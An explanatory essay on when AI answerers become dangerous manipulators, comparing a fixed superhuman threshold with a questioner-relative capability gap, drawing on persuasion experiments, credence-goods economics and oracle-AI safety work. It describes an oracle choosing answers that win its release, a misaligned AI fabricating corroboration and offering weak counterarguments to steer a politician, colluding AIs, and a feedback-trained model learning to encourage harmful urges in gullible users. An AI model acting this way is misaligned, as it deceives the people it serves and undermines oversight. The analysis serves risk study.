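# Manipulation risk from AI answerers: superhuman ability or the gap to the questioner

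## What it means for an AI answerer to mislead a questioner

An AI system that only answers questions can still do harm, because people act on what it tells them. Suppose a chatbot examines a photograph of a harmless mole and replies, in calm and fluent prose, that the uneven border and mixed colours suggest melanoma. A dermatologist with years of experience looking at moles will probably discard the reply, but a frightened patient has no way to check it and may spend a sleepless week or ask for surgery.

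People who worry about misleading AI disagree about when the danger starts. Here, an *answerer* is an AI system that affects the world mainly through its answers, and a *questioner* is the person who asks and may act on the answer. On the *fixed-threshold view*, serious risk begins at one level of AI ability, at or above the human level, so developers can watch for that level. On the *relative view*, risk depends on the *capability gap*, which is the answerer's ability to mislead on a topic minus the questioner's defences on that topic. Those defences are whatever lets a person notice or resist a misleading answer, such as knowledge, careful thought, distrust or a second opinion. If the relative view is right, the danger starts at different levels of AI ability for different people, and some of them have been exposed for years.

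*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the mole example. The researchers asked 623 lay people to sort twelve photographs each into melanoma and ordinary moles, with and without AI help. They chose the photographs so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 percentage points if a language model explained the verdict in plain words, and by 14.6 points if people saw only the verdict and a confidence figure. Wrong advice made almost no difference to the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians. Xu's explanation, in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, is that an expert checks the AI's reasoning against existing knowledge, while a beginner has little to check it against and may count the reasoning itself as evidence.

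The comparison is rough because the physicians had a harder task. They had to name the disease from a photograph with no list of options, and unaided their first guess was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A better comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians and deferred to the AI more than they did. The direction of the effect therefore seems real, but the gap between 21 points and zero doesn't reliably measure how much difference a medical degree makes.

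### Oracles and assistants

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed *oracle AI*, a proposed system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The restriction was meant as a safety measure, because an AI with flawed goals and great power could do enormous damage. The paper considered machines that might far exceed human intelligence, and concluded that even a confined one remained potentially dangerous. Armstrong (2013) named the ways an oracle could still cause harm: traps, social engineering (talking someone into an unwise act, such as handing over access), and people becoming dependent on it. Dependence differs from the other two because it requires neither a hostile goal nor any cunning.

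Today's assistants resemble oracles in that they affect most of their users through text alone. Many can also browse the web or run software, which an oracle cannot, but a person who asks about a mole on their skin sees only the answer. Assistants differ from oracles mostly in who uses them and how. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Nobody selects or briefs these users, who ask about symptoms, money and politics in the same window where they plan dinner. They also reply to the answers, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats prolonged two-way exchange as a new kind of risk because the system can respond to a person's objections.

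### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and error

To persuade someone is to change what they believe or do through communication, honestly or not. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving reasons they can inspect. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts an AI model that gives a person the facts for a sound healthcare decision with one that uses fear to press the person into a bad decision.

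*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as a subset of persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason. It treats deception as the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs, and it excludes coercion because coercion removes options by force. Philosophers are less settled on a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has trouble with ordinary cases. For instance, if manipulation must be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips do not count, because the victim notices them. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) names deception, rational persuasion and coercion as the three concepts that mark out the territory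 of manipulation.

The word "deliberately" in these definitions is hard to apply to an AI answerer. Nothing in the skin study was trying to deceive anyone. An image classifier got the label wrong, and a language model then wrote a plausible rationale for that label. In one case the mole was irregular but benign, and the explanation matched its asymmetry, border and colour to the checklist for melanoma. The explanations relied on criteria that the photograph only partly met more often than they invented clinical signs, which was rare. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

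*Misleading* therefore needs a wider definition than manipulation or deception. An answerer misleads a questioner when it causes a false belief, or a decision against the questioner's interest, whether intentionally or by mistake. This includes *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which can endorse an error the questioner already believes. Honest persuasion towards a true belief and a sound decision is not misleading. Neither is a failed attempt at manipulation, although Akbulut and colleagues would still count it as a harm because it doesn't respect the person's right to think the matter through.

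### Ability and disposition

An answerer may be able to mislead people without tending to do so. Akbulut and colleagues measured the ability as *efficacy* (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour) and the tendency as *propensity* (how often the model uses manipulative tactics). They ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The rest chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Its instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations and not to deceive or invent misinformation in the other half.

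In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions asked for such tactics, and 8.8% did when they did not. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common tactics. But the share of people who changed their views on policy did not differ significantly between the two versions. In finance and health, the explicit instructions raised the success rate on some measures. Counting a model's manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate how well it can influence people.

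The fixed-threshold and relative views disagree about ability. Ability matters less when a system has a harmless disposition. A system that could talk a patient out of treatment, but never steers anybody, poses little threat of manipulation. Ability still matters, though, because whoever deploys a well-behaved model can give it a hidden goal, as the DeepMind researchers did. A system that is not disposed to mislead will also still make mistakes, and fluent prose makes them easier to believe.

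### What gives an answerer an advantage

An AI answerer's most obvious advantage is knowledge that the questioner cannot check. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, where AI systems and people argued for political positions, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Citing sources does not always protect the questioner. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians an assistant that cites its evidence, and overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But some physicians who started with the right answer gave it up when the assistant offered a wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the wrong one in the citations, but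 in only 8 of 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it. The cases are few and were grouped by the physicians' own judgement of the citations, so the figures cannot prove that the citations caused the change.

Speed and volume are easy to mistake for skill in argument. Hackenburg and colleagues set AI against champion debaters in text chat. The debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI averaged 294 words in under a second and was more persuasive. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The lead seems to have come from the quantity of text, though matching coached champions at 55 words a reply also takes considerable skill.

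Giving a model information about the user has increased its persuasiveness less than many people expect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three attempts to use this information. Researchers gave the model each person's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on those data together with nine demographic and political details, and trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The gains were small compared with those from larger models and further training. Akbulut and colleagues cite other work that found messages fitted to a psychological profile significantly more persuasive, so the matter is open. A short questionnaire also provides much less information about a person than months of private conversation would.

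Trust that an AI has already earned can also make people easier to mislead. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, which reports work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) warns that a system may use the rapport it has built to persuade more effectively, and that its influence can grow with repeated exposure. Her team followed 3,500 people for a month and found that they sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. A good track record can have a similar effect without any emotional bond. The AI in the skin study was right about ten of the twelve photographs, so people who simply followed it did well overall but had no protection against its two errors. People sometimes also trust an AI that hasn't earned it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) describes lay readers who found medical answers of low accuracy highly persuasive and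 satisfactory.

An AI answerer can have one of these advantages without the others. For example, a chatbot can argue worse than a debater and still know more about medicine than the patient. Its skill in argument can be compared with that of human persuaders, and *superhuman persuasion* means persuading better than the best of them under comparable conditions. Advantages in knowledge and trust exist only in relation to a particular questioner.

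### How to read a persuasion experiment

Much of the evidence on both sides comes from experiments designed like the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterward participants rated the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways the researchers did not measure, so a difference between them at the end is due to the conversation or to chance.

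Comparing before with after is not enough, since people's ratings can drift when they answer the same question twice. The study therefore had an *active control*: some participants chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The result is a *percentage-point shift* (pp):

shift = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating after the control chat

The researchers also adjusted for where each person started. If the control group ends at 50 and the persuaded group at 63, the shift is 13 percentage points. That shift could come from many people moving a little or a few moving a long way, so it does not mean that 13% of people changed sides.

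Randomly chosen members of the public, acting as persuaders, produced a shift of 4.7 percentage points (pp), with a 95% *confidence interval* of 3.3 to 6.1. The interval reflects sampling uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The AI beat these persuaders by 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7). Coaching the debaters improved their performance by 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5), but this interval includes zero, so coaching may have had no effect.

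What a persuasion study measures depends on its control. Akbulut and colleagues compared their chatbot with one-sided information cards, which can also persuade people, so their results show what the AI adds beyond the cards. Timing matters too. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9. A shift in attitude also doesn't show whether people moved towards the truth. To show that an answerer misled anyone, researchers need questions with known right answers, as in the skin study, or decisions whose harm to the person they can measure.

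A *moderator* is a characteristic, such as age or knowledge, that makes an effect larger or smaller. The relative view predicts strong moderators, so evidence about them is an important test of it, but that evidence is easy to misread. Hackenburg and colleagues tested fourteen moderators and corrected for multiple tests, because fourteen independent tests at the usual 5% error rate have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. The participant's initial attitude and prior knowledge of the issue remained significant after the correction. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 pp among people who knew less and 5.4 pp among those who knew more. The smaller lead could mean that human persuaders did better with informed people, so it doesn't establish that informed people are harder for an AI to persuade.

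## The case for a fixed threshold at or above human ability

The fixed-threshold view fits the early work on oracles, which focused on very powerful machines. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom see no strong reason to think AI would stop at the human level, and they worry about a superintelligent system. But their paper is about controlling the strongest machines, so it doesn't show that weaker ones are harmless.

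Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, concede that in some sense "very weak manipulative Oracles exist today", such as news aggregators that feed readers stories confirming what they already think. They assume an arbitrarily superintelligent oracle anyway, because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. In their model, the oracle chooses one answer from a list, and at least one answer on the list will get it released. An oracle that values release above any other reward will choose that answer every time. If the oracle is superintelligent, it is reasonable to assume that such an answer exists and that the oracle can find it. With a weaker oracle, both depend on who is reading. Even when people have played a confined AI and its keeper, the outcomes have varied.

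The step from hard cases to easy ones also has a gap, which one of their own experiments makes visible. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only on rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. On those occasions an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. When people do read an answer, the oracle earns nothing whatever they do next, so it has no reason to manipulate them. The researchers trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, investors and customers reacted to any forecast they saw, according to a simple rule:

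actual profit = 0.7 × (profit with no forecast) + 0.6 × (forecast profit)

A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast therefore earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero only on the forecasts that nobody read. So this oracle has no incentive to manipulate anyone, yet it still gives its readers wrong numbers. A safeguard against manipulation by a superintelligent AI should also protect people from manipulation by weaker ones, but it doesn't protect them from an AI's mistakes.

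Defenders of the threshold therefore need better reasons than a worst-case assumption, and they have some.

### Societies have adapted to human persuaders

People have always lived among salespeople, preachers, lobbyists and swindlers, and have developed defences such as laws against fraud, courts in which each side has an advocate, and a habit of discounting what sellers say about their goods. Society could cope with an AI that persuades no better than these people, as it already copes with them. Only an AI that persuades better than anyone before it would overcome these defences.

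*Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a version of this argument from a friend of its author. The friend thinks there is "mostly an efficient market for power", in which anyone who gains influence provokes others to resist. A hacker can take over a secure-looking computer in a minute, whereas people notice strange events and push back. A reader commenting on the essay suggests why the threshold may also be high. Persuading others has affected reproductive success for a very long time, so evolution has probably honed persuasion far more than mathematics, and machines should take longer to overtake people at it. The commenter already had doubts about this, and AI systems have now out-persuaded champion debaters in text chat.

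The essay's reply to the friend is that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over whole states with no more than human abilities, and that an AI could do the same through human proxies, backing several at once and dropping those who made no progress. The examples are a little unfair, since most people with such ambitions fail and these three had parties or armies behind them. But human-level persuaders have clearly sometimes beaten every defence a society had, particularly in a crisis.

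People also adapt to the particular persuaders they have met. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, points out that much human scepticism is learned, and that people came to distrust advertising during the twentieth century. They learned to look for cues, above all the seller's interest in making a sale. A chatbot usually has no visible stake in whether the user believes it. It is also fluent and attentive, which takes knowledge and effort for a person but almost none for a language model. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals", which are real but don't allow the listener to draw the conclusions they would draw about a human speaker.

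If Maynard is right, an AI as persuasive as a good salesman could still mislead more people than the salesman would, because they would be less wary of it. Maynard presents this as a hypothesis, and people may also learn to discount fluent machines as they learned to discount advertisements. But the dangerous level of ability would start below the human level and rise only as people learned.

### Vigilance and the small effects of persuasion

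People may be hard to fool. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, some of which assess the speaker and others the claim. They reason that communication could hardly have become so pervasive if listeners usually lost by it, so people must be able to calibrate their trust well enough to gain on average. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but only because everyone is also watching where the others are going.

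Some psychologists think that people automatically believe what they hear and reject it only afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues told participants that they were learning words of the Hopi language, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by TRUE or FALSE. Participants who were distracted when this label appeared tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. People seem to be vigilant mainly about claims that matter to them.

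Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and a co-author of the vigilance paper, told 80,000 Hours that the main problem today is people rejecting accurate information, and that they accept false information less often than most of us suppose. People who distrust vaccines, for example, have all heard accurate information about them and rejected it. Mercier also rejects the idea that our ancestors were gullible and slowly learned to be suspicious. Chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to help them find something. Humans take in far more from others, and in his view they can do so safely because they are good at checking it. Modern media and modern food are both very different from what humans evolved with, but Mercier thinks the damage is smaller than one might expect in both cases. He guesses that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%.

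Research on sales techniques also finds limited effects. The foot-in-the-door technique makes a small request before a large one. Across many studies, its correlation with compliance is only about 0.15 to 0.17, which accounts for 2 to 3% of the variation in what people do. The door-in-the-face technique begins with an outrageous request and retreats to a modest one. A 2012 meta-analysis by Feeley and colleagues found that it made people more likely to say yes, but not significantly more likely to do what they had agreed to. Conversations with an AI can have larger effects, but these can fade. In the study that set AI against champion debaters, most of the shift had gone five to ten months later.

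Social psychologists have also found much larger effects. In Stanley Milgram's standard experiment, 65% of participants obeyed an experimenter's instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum voltage. Haslam and colleagues (2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment and found an overall obedience rate of 43.6%. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the room had given it. So people are fairly good at resisting tricks but rather bad at resisting authority or a unanimous group. An AI adviser with a long record of good answers is closer to an authority like Milgram's experimenter than to a salesman using tricks.

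Mercier's evidence about mass persuasion may not carry over to chatbots either. Mercier explains that people reasonably ignore whatever contradicts their beliefs when they get many messages from strangers and cannot argue back. They are more open in conversation, where a good argument can change their minds even about logic puzzles they felt sure they had solved. A chatbot talks with one person at a time and responds to objections, so the failures of propaganda are weak evidence about how persuasive it can be.

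Openness to argument is risky because people don't seem to reliably reject bad arguments. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's persuasive power favours truth over falsehood. In three experiments with 2,724 Americans, models could talk people into conspiracy theories. Vigilance can also lapse for long periods. In Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, Pascal Boyer describes a group of believers who did not welcome dissenters and made it hard for even a neutral observer to attend their officially public meetings. This is a single case, but it suggests that people's vigilance depends partly on whom they associate with.

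Self-interest might be a stronger defence against manipulation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible at this task. They also object that tests of AI persuasion often put little or nothing at stake for participants, as when a model tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity.

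The complaint is fair, and someone whose opinion on a policy question shifts by a few points may well refuse to hand over their savings. But a misleading answer doesn't have to overcome self-interest, because it can change what people believe is in their interest. The patient with the harmless mole wants to stay alive, and a false diagnosis makes surgery seem necessary.

### Advisers with their own agendas

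Leaders regularly take advice from people whose aims differ from theirs. Technical advisers tend to overstate the threats their own field deals with, and some have political leanings. Leaders trust some of them too much and others too little. This leads to bad decisions, but democracies have survived them. A human-level AI adviser that was about as biased and persuasive as human advisers should do about as much harm. On this argument, the situation changes only when leaders can no longer understand events even with the help of advisers who disagree with one another, and so have to defer.

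*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay from 2026, expresses less confidence that leaders would notice. It describes manipulation that requires no gift for oratory, in which a politician's AI reports that a longtime adviser is secretly working against the politician. The AI has credibility because, when the politician ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Colleagues, a think-tank report and emails from constituents all seem to confirm the story, but all of them trace back in some way to the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the story, the AI selects the weakest counterarguments available.

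The essay assumes AIs that outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold, so it is compatible with a threshold at the human level. Yet much of the AI's influence in the story comes from its position, which a weaker system could also hold. A human adviser has rivals and works limited hours, and the leader usually hears from people who disagree. An AI that summarises the leader's documents, drafts the staff's memos and answers the leader's questions replaces several of these people at once. Sperber and colleagues point out that a widely shared opinion is good evidence only if people came to it independently. If ten advisers have all consulted the same model, their agreement may be no better evidence than one adviser's opinion.

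The analogy also counts only very serious harm. Democracies have survived many disasters that bad advice helped to cause, which is some evidence that human-level advisers rarely bring down a political system, but not that the people who act on their advice escape harm. A patient asking a chatbot about a mole also has no cabinet, opposition or press to raise objections.

### When no human can check the answer

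One reason to expect a change at exactly the level of the best human is that, above it, no human can check the AI's answers. Much of the evidence about adaptation and vigilance concerns typical people in short interactions, and the adviser analogy concerns leaders with staff around them. Neither gives a reason for a change at that particular level.

When a chatbot mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma, a dermatologist can recognise the error. Even if the patient never sees one, someone can still find the error, publish it, warn other patients and press the developer to correct it. But if the chatbot surpasses every dermatologist and disagrees with all of them, nobody can tell by expertise alone whether it is wrong or has found something they missed, so an innocent error could go uncorrected for as long as a deliberate lie.

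A fixed threshold can follow from the relative view's own definition. The capability gap is A − D, where A is the answerer's ability to mislead and D is one person's defences. The person is exposed when the gap is greater than zero. As long as A is below the largest D in the population, someone can still catch the error. That largest D, which belongs to the most capable questioner, is the fixed threshold, because the gap is positive for everyone once A passes it. Nobody can measure A and D on a common scale, so the notation only lays out the argument.

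An answerer that surpasses all humans would affect institutions most. Sperber and colleagues observe that doctors, judges and accountants count as experts because they have proved their competence to people who are even more qualified. No human is more qualified than such an answerer, so it could not prove its competence this way. Sperber and colleagues are pessimistic about individual vigilance across whole populations, where people often accept a reputation only because others accept it. They place more hope in institutions such as courts and peer review, which depend on somebody being able to judge the evidence.

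Other people's dissent also protects those who cannot judge for themselves. In Asch's experiments, conformity fell from about a third to between 5 and 10% when one other person broke with the group, and it fell even when that person gave a different wrong answer. In one version of Milgram's experiment, only 10% of participants went on to the maximum voltage after two other people refused to continue. If nobody can identify an AI's error, potential dissenters have little reason to object except general suspicion.

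The level of AI ability at which human checking fails varies with the question. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The scoring system in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design needs no great intelligence, since it only waits and compares the forecast with what happened. Researchers can check whether a treatment works by running a trial. On questions like these, people could go on catching the errors of an answerer far more capable than themselves. They could not do so where there is no outcome to wait for, as when someone asks whether a law is just, or where the outcome comes too late to help. People can also run out of time to check answers long before they lack the ability to do so.

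Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that people must fall behind at all. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI help. If they are right, a questioner's defences can improve along with the answerer's ability, provided the helper doesn't share the answerer's errors or aims. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the concern that AIs with different goals might collude, and that an AI willing to expose another's lie might not be in a position to do so. A leader who watched two trusted AIs contradict each other might simply pick a favourite, and a cautious leader might lose ground to rivals who trusted their AIs and moved faster. These are conjectures about future systems, but they suggest that the ability of the best unaided human matters less than whether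 people can get a second opinion they have good reason to trust.

When an AI is below the threshold, having a qualified person check its answers helps only if corrections reach people in time and they believe them. People who distrust vaccines had already heard accurate information, and tobacco executives claimed for years that smoking was safe. A dermatologist who discovers next month that a chatbot has been misreading moles can spare later patients an unnecessary operation, but some patients will already have had one.

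## The case that the gap between answerer and questioner decides

For a patient who has already had an unnecessary operation, what mattered was whether they, or someone they asked in time, could see through the answer. The relative view turns this into a general argument:

1. An answerer can mislead a person on a topic only by getting past that person's defences on that topic.
2. Those defences vary widely between people and, for any one person, between topics.
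3. So no single level of AI ability marks the start of the risk.

The claim about getting past defences is almost true by definition, so the argument depends on how much defences vary. If everyone were about equally hard to mislead, an answerer would get past nearly all of us at the same level of ability, and a fixed threshold would describe the risk well. The argument also depends on whether misleading a minority of people counts as serious. Someone who counts only errors that no human can catch as serious could accept the claim about individual defences and still set the threshold at superhuman ability.

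### How laypeople judge experts

In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) takes up a modern form of the problem, in which a novice has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none firm enough to test the experts against. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and past record.

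The experts' arguments are of limited use to a novice. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice cannot find out whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the novice can. A novice can see that a mole has an uneven border, but whether such a border points to melanoma is esoteric for most people. The novice can still watch how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, Goldman counts this as a reasonable though inconclusive sign of greater knowledge. Speed and smoothness are much weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. A person who asks a chatbot usually gets a smooth answer with no rival expert to challenge it.

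Goldman uses Bayes's rule to show why agreement among experts counts for less when they are not independent. Under the rule, a piece of evidence should multiply the odds of a hypothesis by this ratio:

probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false

Suppose a chatbot reports melanoma for 80% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles, so a report of melanoma multiplies the odds by 4. If the odds were 1 to 9 beforehand, they become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If a second chatbot that is equally accurate but errs independently also reports melanoma, the odds are multiplied by 4 again and the probability rises to 64%. But if both chatbots run on the same model and always give the same verdict, the second would agree with the first whether or not the mole is harmless, so the probability should stay at 31%. A patient who doesn't know that the chatbots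 share a model will think melanoma is about twice as likely as the evidence warrants.

Laypeople can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than they can assess the expert's arguments. Goldman cites a 1999 study which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knows who funded a study can discount its result without understanding pharmacology.

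Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence, because a statement that only experts can check today can become one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. People who keep getting such predictions right must know something the rest of us don't. How well this works depends on the topic. A chatbot's user soon finds out whether a spreadsheet formula works, but may never find out whether a different pension would have been better.

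Goldman did not measure how well people use this evidence, but the analysis explains why two people who know equally little about dermatology can have very different defences. One may have a doctor friend, time to wait for a biopsy and some idea of who built the chatbot, while the other may have only the answer on the screen.

### Sellers who know more than their customers

Economists study a similar gap in markets for *credence goods*, such as car repairs and medical treatment, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways a seller can exploit this advantage. *Overtreatment* means selling an expensive repair when a cheap one would do, *undertreatment* means selling a repair too limited to fix the fault, and *overcharging* means billing for more than the seller provided.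 They point out that a customer who can make the diagnosis alone might not face these risks at all.

A seller who knows more than the customer can exploit that gap without any skill in argument. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had language models play the expert in a small market game. Experts only set prices and chose treatments. Each customer had either a big or a small problem, equally likely, and only the expert could find out which. Solving the problem was worth 10 to the customer. The cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and solved both. Without rules to constrain the expert, the selfish strategy is to give everybody the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. The language models earned substantially more than human experts, at the customers' expense.

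Customers could protect themselves by staying out of the market and taking a sure payoff of 1.6. Unless the rules obliged experts to solve the problem, people were less likely to approach an AI expert than a human one. But when customers could verify which treatment they received, models with data from earlier human markets set sensible prices, attracted more customers and then undertreated them on a large scale.

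Erlei's customers all knew equally little about their own problem, so comparing them can't show whether people who know more fare better with the same experts, as the relative view requires. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may recommend unnecessary operations to people who cannot question them, but doctors' families might also be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery, and a simple comparison cannot separate these explanations.

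Taxi rides allow a cleaner test, because a driver who takes a long detour probably hasn't misdiagnosed what the passenger needs. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent three men in their late twenties from the same taxi stand in Athens to the same destination, a minute or two apart, each with a hidden GPS logger. One man named the destination in Greek. Another did the same but added that he wasn't familiar with the city. The third said in English what the second had said in Greek, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare rules either. The men swapped roles between trips.

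The finished study covered 348 rides. Balafoutas (2013) reports in *Don't get taken for a ride* that drivers hardly ever took the apparent locals on detours, while the apparent strangers got detours about twice as long on average. Drivers overcharged about 20% of the English speakers and about 5% of the others. Early results from 174 rides had suggested that drivers also cheated richer-looking passengers more, but the published paper, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), found no effect of apparent income on fraud.

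Because the men swapped roles, their roles affected only how well the driver thought they knew Athens, not how well they actually knew it. So the experiment shows that some sellers pick out customers who seem easy to cheat, but it doesn't show that ignorant passengers are worse at noticing a detour. Balafoutas suggests that patients might protect themselves by mentioning an invented doctor in the family. This bluff could deter a seller who is choosing a victim, but it is useless against an adviser who is sincerely wrong. Most of the Athenian drivers were honest with everyone, although they could have cheated the foreigners as easily as their colleagues did.

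An AI can also learn to pick out easy targets. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Only some users approved when the chatbot encouraged the urge. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change.

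Another language model played the users, and each user's description contained hints about whether they were gullible or independent. Real people are harder to read, and the experiment can't show how many of them would have followed the advice. It does show that a model far less persuasive than the best humans can adapt its behaviour to a weakness in the questioner. A developer who tested this model on typical users would have found almost nothing wrong.

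### A model of the gap

A simple formula makes the difference between the two views more exact. Suppose an answerer gives a misleading answer. The chance that it misleads a particular person is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(a − d)))

Here *a* is the answerer's ability, *d* is the person's defences on the same scale, and a − d is the capability gap. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability and defences are equal, the chance is 50%. The positive number *k* sets how far a given gap moves the chance from 50%, and a larger *k* moves it further. With k = 1, a gap of 2 in the answerer's favour raises the chance to 88%, and a gap of 2 in the person's favour lowers it to 12%.

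To see what this implies for a population, let k become so large that the answerer always misleads people whose defences are below its ability and never misleads anyone else. Suppose also that defences follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of all people then have defences below 0, and about two thirds are between −1 and 1. The share of people an answerer can mislead is the part of the bell curve to the left of *a*:

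| Answerer's ability *a* | Share of people it can mislead |
|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% |
| −1 | 16% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 6 | all but about one in a billion |

The fixed-threshold view describes the top of this curve. If serious risk begins only when nobody can catch the answerer's errors, it begins at about 6 in a population of a billion. The relative view describes the whole curve, including the 2.3% of people already exposed at −2. Most of the change happens in the middle. Going from 2 to 6 takes twice as much progress as going from 0 to 2, but adds only the last 2% of people. If a developer waited for an answerer that could fool everyone, almost everyone would already be exposed by the time it arrived.

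The threshold could still be a good approximation if people's defences varied little or if progress were very fast. If the standard deviation were a tenth as large, an answerer would go from misleading 2.3% of people to misleading 98% with a rise in ability of only 0.4. If ability jumped from −3 to 6 between one release and the next, it would skip the part of the curve that the two views disagree about, though whatever people use before the jump could still mislead some of them.

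Adding luck back in flattens the curve. With k at about 1.7, an answerer at −2 misleads about 8% of people instead of 2.3%, because some well-defended people have an off day, while an answerer at 2 misleads about 92% instead of 98%. Variation between topics matters even more. An answerer at −1 can mislead 16% of people on any one topic. If a person's defences on ten topics were unrelated, it could mislead 82% of people on at least one of them. That figure is surely too high, because a person who is careful about one topic tends to be careful about others. But a dermatologist who easily spots a bad answer about a mole may be unable to judge one about inheritance tax.

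The formula also leaves out how often answers are misleading. For an answerer that isn't trying to deceive, this is its error rate, and a more capable system may make fewer errors while making each one more convincing. Suppose the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, while the chance that a user accepts an error rises from 50% to 90%. The share of answers that mislead the user then falls from 10% to 4.5%, so a wider gap doesn't always mean more harm. A lower error rate doesn't give the same protection against an answerer with a hidden goal, because it can choose when to mislead.

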